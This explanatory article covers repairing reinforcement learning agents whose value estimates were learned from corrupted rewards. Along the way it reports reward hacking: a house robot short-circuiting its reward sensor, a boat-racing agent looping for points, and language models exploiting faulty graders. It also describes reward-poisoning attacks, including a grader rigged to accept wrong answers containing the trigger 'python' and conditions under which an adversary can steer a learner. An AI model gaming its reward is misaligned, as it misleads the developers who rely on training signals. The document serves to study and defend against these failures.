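# Repairing corrupted value estimates in reinforcement learning agents that revisit the corrupted states

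## How a faulty reward becomes a faulty value estimate

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It takes the reward as given, so if the reward is wrong, the program learns the wrong thing and retains it after someone has fixed the reward. Correcting what the program learned is a separate job, and it is harder when the program will keep returning to the situations in which the fault arose.

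### Rewards, policies and value estimates

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent is in a state (a situation, such as a chess position), takes an action (such as a chess move), and receives a reward, which is a single number. A state-action pair is a state and one action available in it. The agent's policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that it uses to choose actions.

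A reward covers only one step. A chess move that wins a pawn can lose the game ten moves later, so many agents also keep value estimates. A value estimate, or Q-value, is the agent's learned prediction of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there. It is written Q(s,a). The agent learns these estimates from rewards and uses them to choose its actions. Most of the difficulty of repair arises because designers can change the reward quickly, but the agent keeps acting on estimates it learned from the old one.

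An agent that always took its best-rated action would learn nothing about the others, so it sometimes explores by trying one of them. In the common ε-greedy scheme, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the best-rated one.

### Two update rules

The agent improves its value estimates a little after each step. One standard rule, SARSA, is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

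The agent was in state s, took action a, received reward r, arrived in state s' and there chose action a'. These five items give the algorithm its name. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The sum r + γQ(s',a') is the target, a new estimate of the value of the pair (s, a), and the bracketed term is the gap between the target and the old estimate. The step size α sets the fraction of the gap to close, so with α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target. Because the target contains another value estimate, the agent is partly learning one estimate from another, which is called bootstrapping.

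Q-learning differs in one term:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

where the maximum runs over all actions a' available in s'. SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, including any exploratory one, and therefore learns the value of the policy that the agent is following. That is on-policy learning. Q-learning uses the best-rated next action whether or not the agent takes it. It learns about a policy that never explores while the agent follows one that does, and so it is off-policy.

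In a textbook task, an agent must cross a grid beside a cliff, and the shortest route runs along the edge. When the agent takes one step in ten at random, Q-learning settles on the edge route, and the agent sometimes falls off. SARSA settles on a longer route farther from the cliff, because its value estimates for the edge take the falls into account.

SARSA and Q-learning both update only the entry for the state-action pair that the agent has just visited, and the policy determines which pairs those are. For repair, this similarity matters at least as much as the difference between the two rules. The proof that Q-learning reaches the right values assumes that every pair keeps being updated. If the agent never revisits a pair whose entry is wrong, the entry stays wrong. An agent that also keeps a model of its environment can revise a decision by planning, without going back, but SARSA and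 Q-learning keep no such model. Large systems complicate this because they have too many states for a table; backgammon alone has about 10^20. They instead use function approximation, which stores values or policies in shared parameters, usually those of a neural network, so changing one entry changes others too.

Policy-gradient methods store what they learn in the parameters that set the probability of each action. They make an action more probable when it earns more reward than a baseline. Some also learn value estimates to serve as that baseline, but the action probabilities determine the behaviour. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method for language models, uses no value estimates and instead scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. A fault in a model trained this way is a kind of answer that has become too probable, and an engineer has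 no table entry to overwrite. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong answers. In one arithmetic experiment they review, researchers rigged the grader to approve wrong answers that contained the trigger "python". The trained model then got 0.6% of problems right at the first attempt, against 85.6% for a model trained with a clean grader.

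### True reward and observed reward

The fault has a formal definition, which comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They begin from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of possible rewards R, and a function T that gives the probability of each next state. Their corrupt-reward version adds two things. One is the true reward function Ṙ, which expresses what the designers want the agent to maximise. The other is a corruption function C, which takes a state and its true reward and returns the number that the agent receives. The observed reward is then

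R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s leaves the true reward unchanged in a sound state and changes it in a corrupt one. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, C_s turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. Another is an agent in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets repeatedly, collecting a high score while losing every race. The boat is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes such behaviour to the use of proxies, which are measures a developer can compute, such as passing a set of tests, that only partly track what the developer wants, such as working code.

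Corruption in this sense is worse than noise. If a sensor's errors are random and centered on the right number, they average out over many visits. In the shower, the error is always in the same direction, so more visits only make the agent more confident in the wrong number.

The agent also cannot tell from its rewards alone that they are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues prove this by showing that any true reward function on a scale from 0 to 1 can be inverted, so that good states become bad ones, and the corruption function adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent sees identical data in both cases, but any behavior that does well under one reward function does badly under the other. If every corruption function is possible, no policy can bring its worst-case loss of true reward below half that of the worst policy. This premise is extreme, since designers nearly always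 know something about where their sensors or tests can be trusted, but the result does mean that the knowledge needed for a repair has to come from outside the reward signal.

The definition attaches rewards to states, whereas SARSA and Q-learning work with state-action pairs. Everitt and colleagues note that this makes little formal difference, because a larger set of states can encode the pairs. The definition also treats C as fixed, which describes a fault that is still there. Describing a fault that someone has since removed requires C to change from corrupt to harmless during the agent's lifetime, while the agent keeps its old estimates.

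### One state, two actions

A very small example shows most of what can go wrong. It has one state and two actions. The agent picks an action, collects the reward, and the episode ends. Because there is no next state, the γ term is zero, so SARSA and Q-learning have the same update rule.

| Action | True reward | Reward observed in training | Agent's value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
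| Faulty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the estimate for the faulty action starts at 0 and α is 0.1. The first try moves it to 0.1, the second to 0.19, and after 22 tries it is about 0.90 and still approaching 1. By then the agent prefers the faulty action. With ε = 0.1, it takes that action 95% of the time and the honest one 5% of the time. Its average observed reward is 0.975, which looks excellent on a training chart, but its average true reward is only 0.025.

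Bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state has one move, which earns no reward and leads to the choice between the two actions. If γ is 0.9, Q-learning will estimate that move's value at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The correct value, for an agent that then takes the honest action, is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The estimate is twice what it should be, even though the reward for the earlier move was correct.

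### What a corrected reward reaches

An agent that has learned from faulty rewards can have faults in three separate places: the reward channel (the sensor, test suite or grader that produces the reward), the learned values or policy, and the stored data. Many agents keep a replay buffer of past experience to reuse in training, and developers of language models often save model-written answers that scored well and train later models on them.

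A case at OpenAI involved all three. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its language models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one reward channel, a signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit also spread beyond the cases the signal rewarded. As mentions rose during training under the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, where the signal did not apply. OpenAI also found many goblins in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, which produced more goblins than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

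OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. Because OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, it is unclear how much each contributed. The episode does show why a developer might have to address the reward, the data and the finished model.

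After an attempted fix, the reward may still be wrong or may now be correct, and the two cases call for quite different treatment. In persisting corruption, the agent still receives the wrong reward at some state-action pairs. The faulty action in the example still gives a reward of 1, which matches the current estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. If an engineer reset the estimate to 0, the next visits would raise it to 0.1, then 0.19, and back toward 1 as before. In past corruption, the reward is now correct everywhere, and only the values or the policy that the agent learned earlier are wrong. The faulty action now gives its true reward of 0, so the next visit lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.9, and later visits lower it further. The agent will make those visits unprompted because it still rates the faulty action highest.

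Stored data can prolong the corruption after the live reward is corrected. If the replay buffer still holds records in which the faulty action earned a reward of 1, training on them reintroduces the error into the value estimate. For the learner, the corruption persists until someone relabels or deletes those records.

After past corruption, correcting the reward repairs the value estimates only if the agent keeps learning and keeps visiting the affected state-action pairs. Each update then closes a fraction of the gap between the estimate and the correct value. Editing the reward program changes no entry in the agent's table, so the values stay wrong if training has stopped or the agent never returns to those pairs. Never returning is a real danger when the error makes a good action look worthless, since the agent then has little reason to try it. In persisting corruption, the question of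 repair hardly applies because nobody has yet corrected the reward at the pairs that matter.

### How common faulty rewards are

Faulty rewards are routine in the training of current language models. Much of that training relies on automatic checkers that compare a final answer with a reference or run code against tests. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) stresses that a checker is an ordinary program that can fail at every step. Gupta and Joshi report that, on one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers. Only the acceptance of wrong answers resembles the faulty action in the example. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) re-ran 873 software fixes from a public training set, all of which had passed their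 tests. A language-model review judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. The figure was 5.4% in a second public set and 2.3% in a third. No person labelled these cases, and a different model's review of the first set gave a higher count, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of a few per cent, perhaps ten. Public sets also do not settle the rate inside the large companies, although Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance and that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it, so even a low error rate can do great harm.

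### Four views on repair

People disagree about what to do next, mainly over which part of the system to trust. One view is that developers should fix the reward and just continue training, because further visits will correct the estimates. Another is that they must first control what the agent explores, because every visit to a state-action pair that still gives the wrong reward teaches the agent the same error again. A more drastic view is that they should discard what the agent learned, either by rollback, which means returning to a copy of the model saved before the corruption began, or by unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the bad data. The remaining view is that they should edit the learned behaviour directly, by overwriting the wrong estimate or changing the parameters that produce it.

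## The case for correcting the reward and continuing to train

The simplest repair is to correct the reward and let the agent keep learning. The best reason to expect this to work is that the agent keeps choosing the action it overrates, so once the reward is right, revisits give it evidence against the error, fastest where the error affects its behaviour most. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) calls this corrective feedback. Nobody has to find the wrong estimates, and the agent keeps everything it learned correctly.

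### How fast clean visits remove an error

For an action that ends the episode, the update is Q ← Q + α(r − Q). The error, e = Q − r, is the gap between the estimate and the correct reward. Subtracting r from both sides of the update shows that one clean visit turns e into (1 − α)e, so after n clean visits the error is (1 − α)^n e. The number of corrupted visits does not appear in this formula. Whether the agent took the faulty action a hundred times or a hundred thousand, its estimate is close to 1 and falls at the same rate.

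In the two-action example, the faulty action's estimate after n clean visits is 0.9^n. It falls from 0.53 after six visits to 0.48 after seven, below the honest action's 0.5. Until then the agent takes the faulty action 95% of the time, so it switches to the honest action after seven or eight episodes. After the switch, it takes the faulty action only about once in 20 episodes, through random exploration, so the remaining error shrinks much more slowly. Getting the estimate below 0.1 takes another 15 visits, or about 300 episodes. The behaviour therefore recovers long before the estimate does, but this lag is mostly harmless, because if the agent starts to prefer the faulty action again, it will take that action often and correct the estimate quickly.

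All of this assumes past corruption. In persisting corruption r is still 1, and the same formula holds the estimate there.

### Step sizes that shrink

Many learning algorithms reduce the step size as visits accumulate. The simplest version uses a step size of 1/n on the nth visit, which makes the estimate a plain average of every reward so far. After N corrupted rewards of 1 and m clean rewards of 0, that average is N/(N + m). It drops below 0.5 only when m exceeds N, so the repair takes longer the longer the fault lasted. The table gives the number of clean visits needed to bring the faulty action's estimate down from 1.

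| Step size | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| Plain average, after 1,000 corrupted visits | 1,001 | 9,001 | 99,001 |

Agents use shrinking steps because rewards are usually noisy. With a constant α of 0.1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the right value with a standard deviation of about 23% of the reward's own. The standard conditions for convergence are that the step sizes add up to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The first condition lets the agent overcome any starting error, and the second makes the fluctuations die away. The sequence 1/n meets both, so an averaging agent eventually recovers. An agent whose steps shrink faster may not. With steps of 1/n², an agent that has made 1,000 corrupted visits can remove only about a thousandth of the error, however many clean visits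 follow. An engineer who lowers the learning rate almost to zero at the end of training, and only then discovers the fault, has much the same problem.

Anyone who knows when the reward was wrong can simply restart the visit count at the moment of the fix, so that the next clean reward has a step size of 1 and replaces the old average. A constant step size doesn't require this knowledge, and it may reduce accuracy less than the convergence conditions suggest. Sutton, Koop and Silver, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, give a simple problem in which nothing changes and an algorithm that keeps tracking the best solution still beats any algorithm that converges to one. Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, predict losses (rewards with the sign reversed) with a constant step of 1/4 when they want a guarantee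 that holds under slowly changing losses, and with a plain average when they want one suited to stable losses. With a step of 1/4, the value estimate for the faulty action would fall below 0.5 on the third clean visit.

### Underrated pairs

A faulty reward can also make a good action look bad, as when a checker rejects correct answers. Suppose the honest action is worth 0.5 but the old reward for it was 0, so the agent estimates its value at 0. The only alternative is a mediocre action worth 0.2, which the agent rates correctly. After the reward is fixed, an agent that never explores will keep choosing the mediocre action. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the agent needs five visits with the corrected reward for its estimate of the honest action to exceed 0.2, and it makes one about every 20 episodes. Recovery therefore takes around 100 episodes, or around 1,000 with ε = 0.01, compared with seven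 or eight for the overrated action.

Psychologists and economists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it occurs even when the learner samples a disappointing option less often rather than avoiding it altogether. In one example, payoffs vary around a true mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two, then draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. After the extra draws, an early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 on average, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. Across many learners, the mean final average is −0.141 and 58.7% end up below zero, although each learner simply averages its draws. Denrell proves the same bias for learners that use a constant step size. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so an agent that keeps exploring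 eventually recovers from an underrated pair, but it takes longer than recovering from an overrated one.

### Corruption in the first episodes

More careful exploration may not solve this. Many algorithms explore by optimism. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value, which shrinks as the action is tried more often, and take the action with the highest total. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) warns that corruption confined to the first episodes can do "irrevocable damage" to standard algorithms, because they rely on those episodes for exploration.

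The reason is that corrupted visits shrink the bonus just as clean ones do. Constants aside, the bonus that Lykouris and colleagues build on is √(17.5/N) for an action with N visits, in a run of a million one-step episodes with two actions and a 5% allowance for error. Suppose the actions are truly worth 0.5 and 0.2, but a dead sensor reports 0 for both during the first 900 episodes. The agent alternates between them and ends with 450 visits to each, so both have an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 0.197. If the sensor is then repaired and the agent happens to try the worse action next, the reward of 0.2 lifts that action's estimate plus bonus slightly above 0.197. The sum stays above 0.197 for the rest of the run, so the agent never returns to the better action in more than 999,000 episodes, even though every reward it receives in them is correct. An ε-greedy agent with a constant step size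 would recover in about 100 episodes, but it would keep taking random actions forever.

Lykouris and colleagues run about log T learners side by side, where T is the total number of steps, without trying to identify the corrupted episodes. Learner ℓ keeps each episode with a probability of about 2^−ℓ. In the sensor example, learner 10 would keep roughly one episode in 1,024, so on average it would keep about one of the 900 bad ones, and a slightly wider bonus is enough to offset that. But it learns slowly because it discards nearly every episode.

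The slow learners therefore restrict which actions the fast ones can take. Before each episode, a learner computes an upper and a lower bound on the value of every action, removes any action whose upper bound is below another's lower bound, and passes the remaining actions to the next, less cautious learner, which must choose from them. Once learner 10 has enough clean data to show that the worse action is worse, it removes that action, and the learners below it with corrupted estimates have to use the better one. In tasks with several steps, different learners may steer towards different states, which leaves the cautious ones without data on the states where the fast ones act. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more cautious learner in the middle of an episode.

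The guarantee concerns regret, the total reward lost in comparison with the best policy. For C corrupted episodes of H steps each, S states and A actions, it is

Regret = (C + 1) · Õ(min{√(SAT), G} + AS(C + S)) · poly(H)

Õ leaves out logarithmic factors, poly(H) is some power of H, and G measures difficulty and is small when the best action is clearly better than the others. If C stays fixed as the run gets longer, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The algorithm does not need C as an input, and the bound covers corrupted transitions between states as well as corrupted rewards.

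### Better bounds since 2019

The weakness of the result is that C multiplies √T. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) reduced the dependence to √T + C, still without needing to know C. Its algorithm runs several learners that each assume a different amount of corruption, and does nearly as well as the best of them. Assuming little corruption makes a learner fast but fragile, while assuming a lot makes it safe but wasteful. With 900 corrupted episodes in a million, and ignoring every factor except C and T, the earlier bound is about 1.7 million, which is more than the agent could lose, and the newer one is 1,900. Bounds for one-state problems had improved in the same way a little earlier. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), corruption multiplied the other terms in a 2018 bound,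 and a 2019 bound improved on this by adding it instead.

The √T + C bound cannot be improved in general, since *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) notes that a matching lower bound exists. Sharper bounds are available in special cases. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) obtains U + √(UC) when only the losses are corrupted, where U grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) has a bound of the same form for agents that see only one total per episode. For large C, these bounds are much smaller than one that adds C, but Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi measure regret on the losses the agent observed, including the corrupted ones. Someone repairing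 an agent cares about the true reward, and converting the bound to regret on the true reward adds C back.

Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, settle how fast regret grows in a one-state problem where d features describe each action and an adversary sees the agent's choice before altering its reward. Their bound grows as d√T + dC, down from √(d³T) + dC, where T is the number of rounds and C is the amount of corruption. Their account of the attack matters more for repair than this rate. Algorithms of this type divide each observed reward by the probability of the action that earned it, so an adversary who alters only the rewards of an action taken 5% of the time multiplies the effect of each alteration by 20. An underrated action depends on a few exploratory visits to recover, and those are the visits where a leftover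 error does the most damage in these algorithms.

### Agents that forget

When values are stored in a table, a corrected estimate stays corrected. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network in place of the table, can learn that a state is disastrous, stop going there, and then forget. Disasters become a smaller and smaller share of its training data, while updates for other states change the parameters that all states share. Eventually the agent tries the disastrous state again.

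Lipton and colleagues tested a DQN on a deliberately easy game. The player earns more reward the higher she stands on a hill, but dies if she goes past the top. The DQN soon learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always moving uphill. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second network that predicts the probability of a disaster within a few steps. Half of its training examples always come from a permanent store of dangerous states, so it cannot forget them. The agent subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a factor λ, from its learning target. On the hill, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 episodes, while replaying the disasters more often without it did no better than the ordinary DQN. Results on Atari games were mixed. The agent with intrinsic fear scored higher in both Asteroids and Seaquest, but it died less often in Asteroids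 and about as often in Seaquest.

Lipton and colleagues also bound the reward lost to the penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction p of its time near danger, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λp. With p = 0.01, this bound is a negligible 0.005 for the λ of 0.5 they used on Atari, but it is 0.4 for the λ of 40 they used on the hill, so the guarantee is weak there. The method also needs a person to identify which states are disasters.

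A year later, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) found the same forgetting in Pong. The agent was penalized for trying to enter a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and the penalty was larger than anything it could win in a game. A human, and later a trained classifier, blocked every attempt, so attempts could be counted without any succeeding. The agent kept trying throughout training. It made 0.012 attempts per episode under normal training and 0.079 when it always took its most probable action, so random action selection was not the cause. With the learning rate set to zero, attempts fell to 0.003 per episode, and to none when the agent also stopped acting randomly. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a forbidden action still fluctuated between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

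These experiments used small networks and a correct reward throughout, so they are evidence about forgetting but only indirect evidence about recovery from corruption. Still, an agent that has just learned to avoid an overrated action can forget that action's value in the same way as it can forget the bottom of the Pong screen. It will probably relapse, revisit the affected states some number of times with the corrected reward, and recover again. This is tolerable if the faulty action does little harm, but not if taking it once does serious harm.

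### What the view has to assume

Continuing to train works only if the reward is clean at every state-action pair the agent revisits, and a partial fix may not be enough. If the faulty action still gives a reward of 1 on 60% of visits and 0 on the rest, its estimate settles near 0.6, above the uncorrupted action's 0.5, and the agent keeps choosing it. At 10% the estimate settles near 0.1, which is wrong but harmless. If nothing limits the size of a false reward, even 1% is too much, since a reward of 100 on one visit in a hundred brings the average back to 1. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Mitra, 2025) and *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) both use robust statistics to limit the harm from such mixtures. The regret bounds above do not protect against persistent corruption. C then grows with the number of episodes, and Schlisselberg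 and colleagues point out that the best existing bounds become linear, so the agent may lose a fixed amount per episode forever, even if only one state is corrupt. Their own algorithms avoid this for corrupted transitions, but they treat the delivered losses as correct, so they cannot correct a wrong reward.

The agent must also keep learning and sampling. It has to explore enough to reach the state-action pairs it undervalues, and if it uses a neural network, it must occasionally train on the pairs it has learned to avoid in order to retain what it learned about them.

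The recovery calculation also assumes that each value can be corrected independently. This holds in the two-action example, where the target is the true reward and updating one entry does not change the other. When the target contains other estimates and the entries share parameters, an error can persist no matter how often the agent revisits the state, as Robohub's article goes on to show. Policy-gradient agents can also be slow to abandon an action that has become very probable.

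## The case for controlling exploration first

If some state-action pairs still give the wrong reward, an agent that can reach them will relearn the error after any cleanup. Advocates of this approach therefore want to control which actions the agent tries, or which experiences it learns from, before repairing its value estimates. This matters in practice because a fix to the rewards can easily miss some pairs without anyone noticing.

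### A reset and a relapse

Suppose an engineer patches the grader in the two-action example, but the patch only lowers the faulty action's observed reward from 1 to 0.6, while its true reward is still 0. The engineer also resets the agent's estimate for that action to 0. The agent now prefers the honest action, and its average true reward rises from 0.025 to 0.475, so the repair looks finished.

Exploration then undoes the repair. With α = 0.1, the faulty action's estimate after n tries is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9^n), which is just under 0.5 after 17 tries and 0.51 after 18. With ε = 0.1, the agent tries that action about once in 20 steps, so the 18th try comes after about 360 steps. From then on the agent takes the faulty action 95% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.025 again. This looks like an improvement on the training chart, because the average observed reward rises from 0.505 to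 0.595.

| Observed reward for the faulty action after the patch | Visits until it overtakes the honest action | Steps with ε = 0.1 | Steps with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 7 | 140 | 1,400 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 360 | 3,600 |
| 0.51 | 38 | 760 | 7,600 |
| 0.4 | Never | Never | Never |

The reset therefore holds, even after an imperfect patch, whenever the remaining false reward is smaller than what the best honest alternative pays.

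Exploring less only postpones the relapse, though the delay can be very long. If the exploration rate at step t is 1/t, the 18 visits take more than 10^15 steps. But under the same schedule, the agent would also rarely try a good action that it underrates, so the schedule is safe only for someone who knows that all the errors are overestimates.

A fix can easily be incomplete, because whoever makes it has to find every fault. In Rajan's audit, two models disagreed about how many solutions in one set were wrong. If the longer list was right, an engineer who repaired only the tests behind the shorter list would have left faults in place. Anthropic either fixes faulty training environments or removes them. Fixing an environment relies on the patch being complete, whereas removing it is a crude form of exploration control that works even if nobody has understood the fault.

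### Where Q-learning ends up

The relapse doesn't depend on the example being so small. In any Markov decision process, the correct values for an agent that acts optimally satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s',a')]

Here R(s,a) is the average reward for the pair, and E averages over the possible next states s'. The right-hand side defines the Bellman operator, which turns one table of values into another. The correct table is the operator's fixed point, the only table it leaves unchanged. Applying the operator to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size, so applying it repeatedly to any starting table converges to the fixed point.

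Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, consider an adversary that replaces the rewards in each round with probability p. They prove that Q-learning still converges, but to the fixed point of a perturbed Bellman operator, in which the average corrupted reward takes the place of R(s,a). The learner is in effect solving a different decision process, whose rewards are the corrupted averages. Its final values don't depend on its initial ones, so resetting the values changes only how long the agent takes to converge.

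The wrong fixed point can be arbitrarily far from the right one, even if p is small. In one state of Maity and Mitra's example, the left action gives a reward of d, the right action gives −d, and both lead to the same expected future rewards. If d = 1 and the adversary replaces these rewards with −299 and 299 on 1% of visits (p = 1%), the average rewards become −2 and 2, and Q-learning assigns the wrong action the higher value. Larger false rewards move the learned values further from the correct ones.

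The theorem assumes that the learner updates every state-action pair in every round. An agent that chooses its own actions is guaranteed to reach the same fixed point only if it keeps trying every pair. Controlling exploration is attractive because a corrupted pair's false reward cannot affect the estimates unless the agent visits that pair.

### How little corruption is enough

A fault can hold a bad policy in place even if the agent rarely encounters the fault. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly when this is possible in linear Markov decision processes. In such a process, each state-action pair has a list of numerical features, and its reward and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features. An adversary wants to make the learner follow a target policy in nearly every episode, with a total change to the rewards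 that grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

To decide whether this can be done, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues solve an optimization problem. They look for alternative reward weights, within a size limit, that leave the reward for every target action unchanged and make that action better than all others by the largest possible margin in every state that the target policy visits. If this margin is positive, the attack succeeds against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, and it requires little total change to the rewards. The adversary changes a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy, which such a learner does less and less often. If the margin is zero or negative, at least one standard learner resists every attack that changes the rewards so little.

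The two-action example shows both outcomes. Suppose the adversary wants the agent to take the faulty action, whose true reward is 0. If each action has its own feature, the adversary can leave that reward unchanged and report −0.1 for the honest action instead of 0.5. The agent then settles on the faulty action and receives false rewards only when it explores. Now suppose the actions share a single feature, equal to 1 for the honest action and 0.5 for the faulty one, with a true weight of 0.5. The faulty action's true reward is then 0.25. Leaving it unchanged fixes the weight at 0.5, so the attack fails because the honest action must keep its higher reward of 0.5.

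An engineer who checks a random sample of rewards after the low-corruption attack will find almost all of them correct. The few wrong ones are for the action the agent has abandoned, and they keep the agent from returning to it. Most real faults are accidents rather than attacks, so the result describes a worst case. It also applies strictly only to linear processes. When Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated more complex environments with learned linear features, they found that the result predicted how hard those environments were to poison, but they caution that the guarantee may not carry over to the original environment.

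### Two experiments with corruption that never stopped

Everitt and colleagues tested persisting corruption on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The agent could move or stay put, the task never reset, and each agent ran 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 settled on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, its average observed reward was 0.923 and its average true reward was 0.009. The true average was the same with four goal tiles. Under softmax exploration, the agent takes every action with some probability but favours those with higher estimates. This did slightly better, with a true average of 0.035 with one goal tile and 0.111 with four.

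A better learning algorithm would not necessarily have avoided this failure. The no-free-lunch theorem described earlier allows for every possible corruption function, but Everitt and colleagues also prove a second negative result under much more favorable conditions, in which the agent can stay in any state, many states give high reward, and as few as two are corrupt. Even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can lose nearly all the available reward, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt and may settle on a corrupt state that only looks best.

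The other experiment gave a less clear result. Majadas, García and Fernández (2021), in *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, trained SARSA agents on 50 random 20-by-20 grids. Each grid had obstacles and goals worth 0.25, 0.5 and 1, placed 20 to 25 steps from the start. Only the goals gave rewards. The agents learned undisturbed for 1,000 episodes. After that, each time an agent reached a goal, an adversary reversed the sign of the reward with probability p.

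With p = 0.3, performance fell sharply within a few episodes at every exploration rate. The ε-greedy agents with low exploration then partly recovered, but the softmax agents did not recover. Majadas and colleagues attribute the partial recovery to the fact that agents that explore little reach a goal more often and so still collect more positive rewards than negative ones. When p exceeded 0.4, all the agents learned wrong policies.

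Under the perturbed Bellman operator, reversing the sign 30% of the time multiplies every average goal reward by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which shrinks all the values but leaves the best route the same. The agents fail because several reversals can happen in a row. They used a step size of 0.125, so if the estimate for the last step to a goal worth 1 has settled near 0.4, three consecutive reversals push it below zero. Moves that have never led to any reward have an estimate of zero, so the agent now prefers them and stops going to the goal. With p = 0.4, the average is still positive, at 0.2 of the true reward, but two consecutive reversals are enough. Majadas and colleagues also identify consecutive attacks as the main cause of damage, and they found that destroying the policies took the fewest total attacks when every episode was corrupted.

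This experiment only partly supports the case for controlling exploration. The agents that did best made the fewest random moves, but they also kept returning to the corrupted goals, where most rewards were still correct. They would have done worse if kept away. On the grid with the corrupt tile, every visit to the tile gave the wrong reward, and staying away was the only good policy. Neither experiment shows how agents behave after corruption ends, because it lasted until the end of both.

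### Quantilisation

Adding ordinary randomness to the agent's choices offers little protection. Everitt and colleagues give an example with many actions, where one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one. An ε-greedy agent prefers the corrupt state, and its random actions usually lead there too.

Quantilisation, an idea Everitt and colleagues take from Jessica Taylor, randomizes over good-looking states instead of actions. In the simplest version, the agent:

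1. wanders at random until it has visited every state;
2. lists all the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold δ;
3. picks one of them at random, goes there and stays.

The method works if many states have high true reward and few are corrupt. Suppose one of 25 states is corrupt, the threshold δ is 0.8, and at least a fifth of the states have a true reward of 0.8 or more. The list then has at least five states, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most a fifth of the time. The agent's expected true reward is at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 per step. With q corrupt states out of |S|, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/|S|), and the average loss is at most 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the average loss is at most about 0.06.

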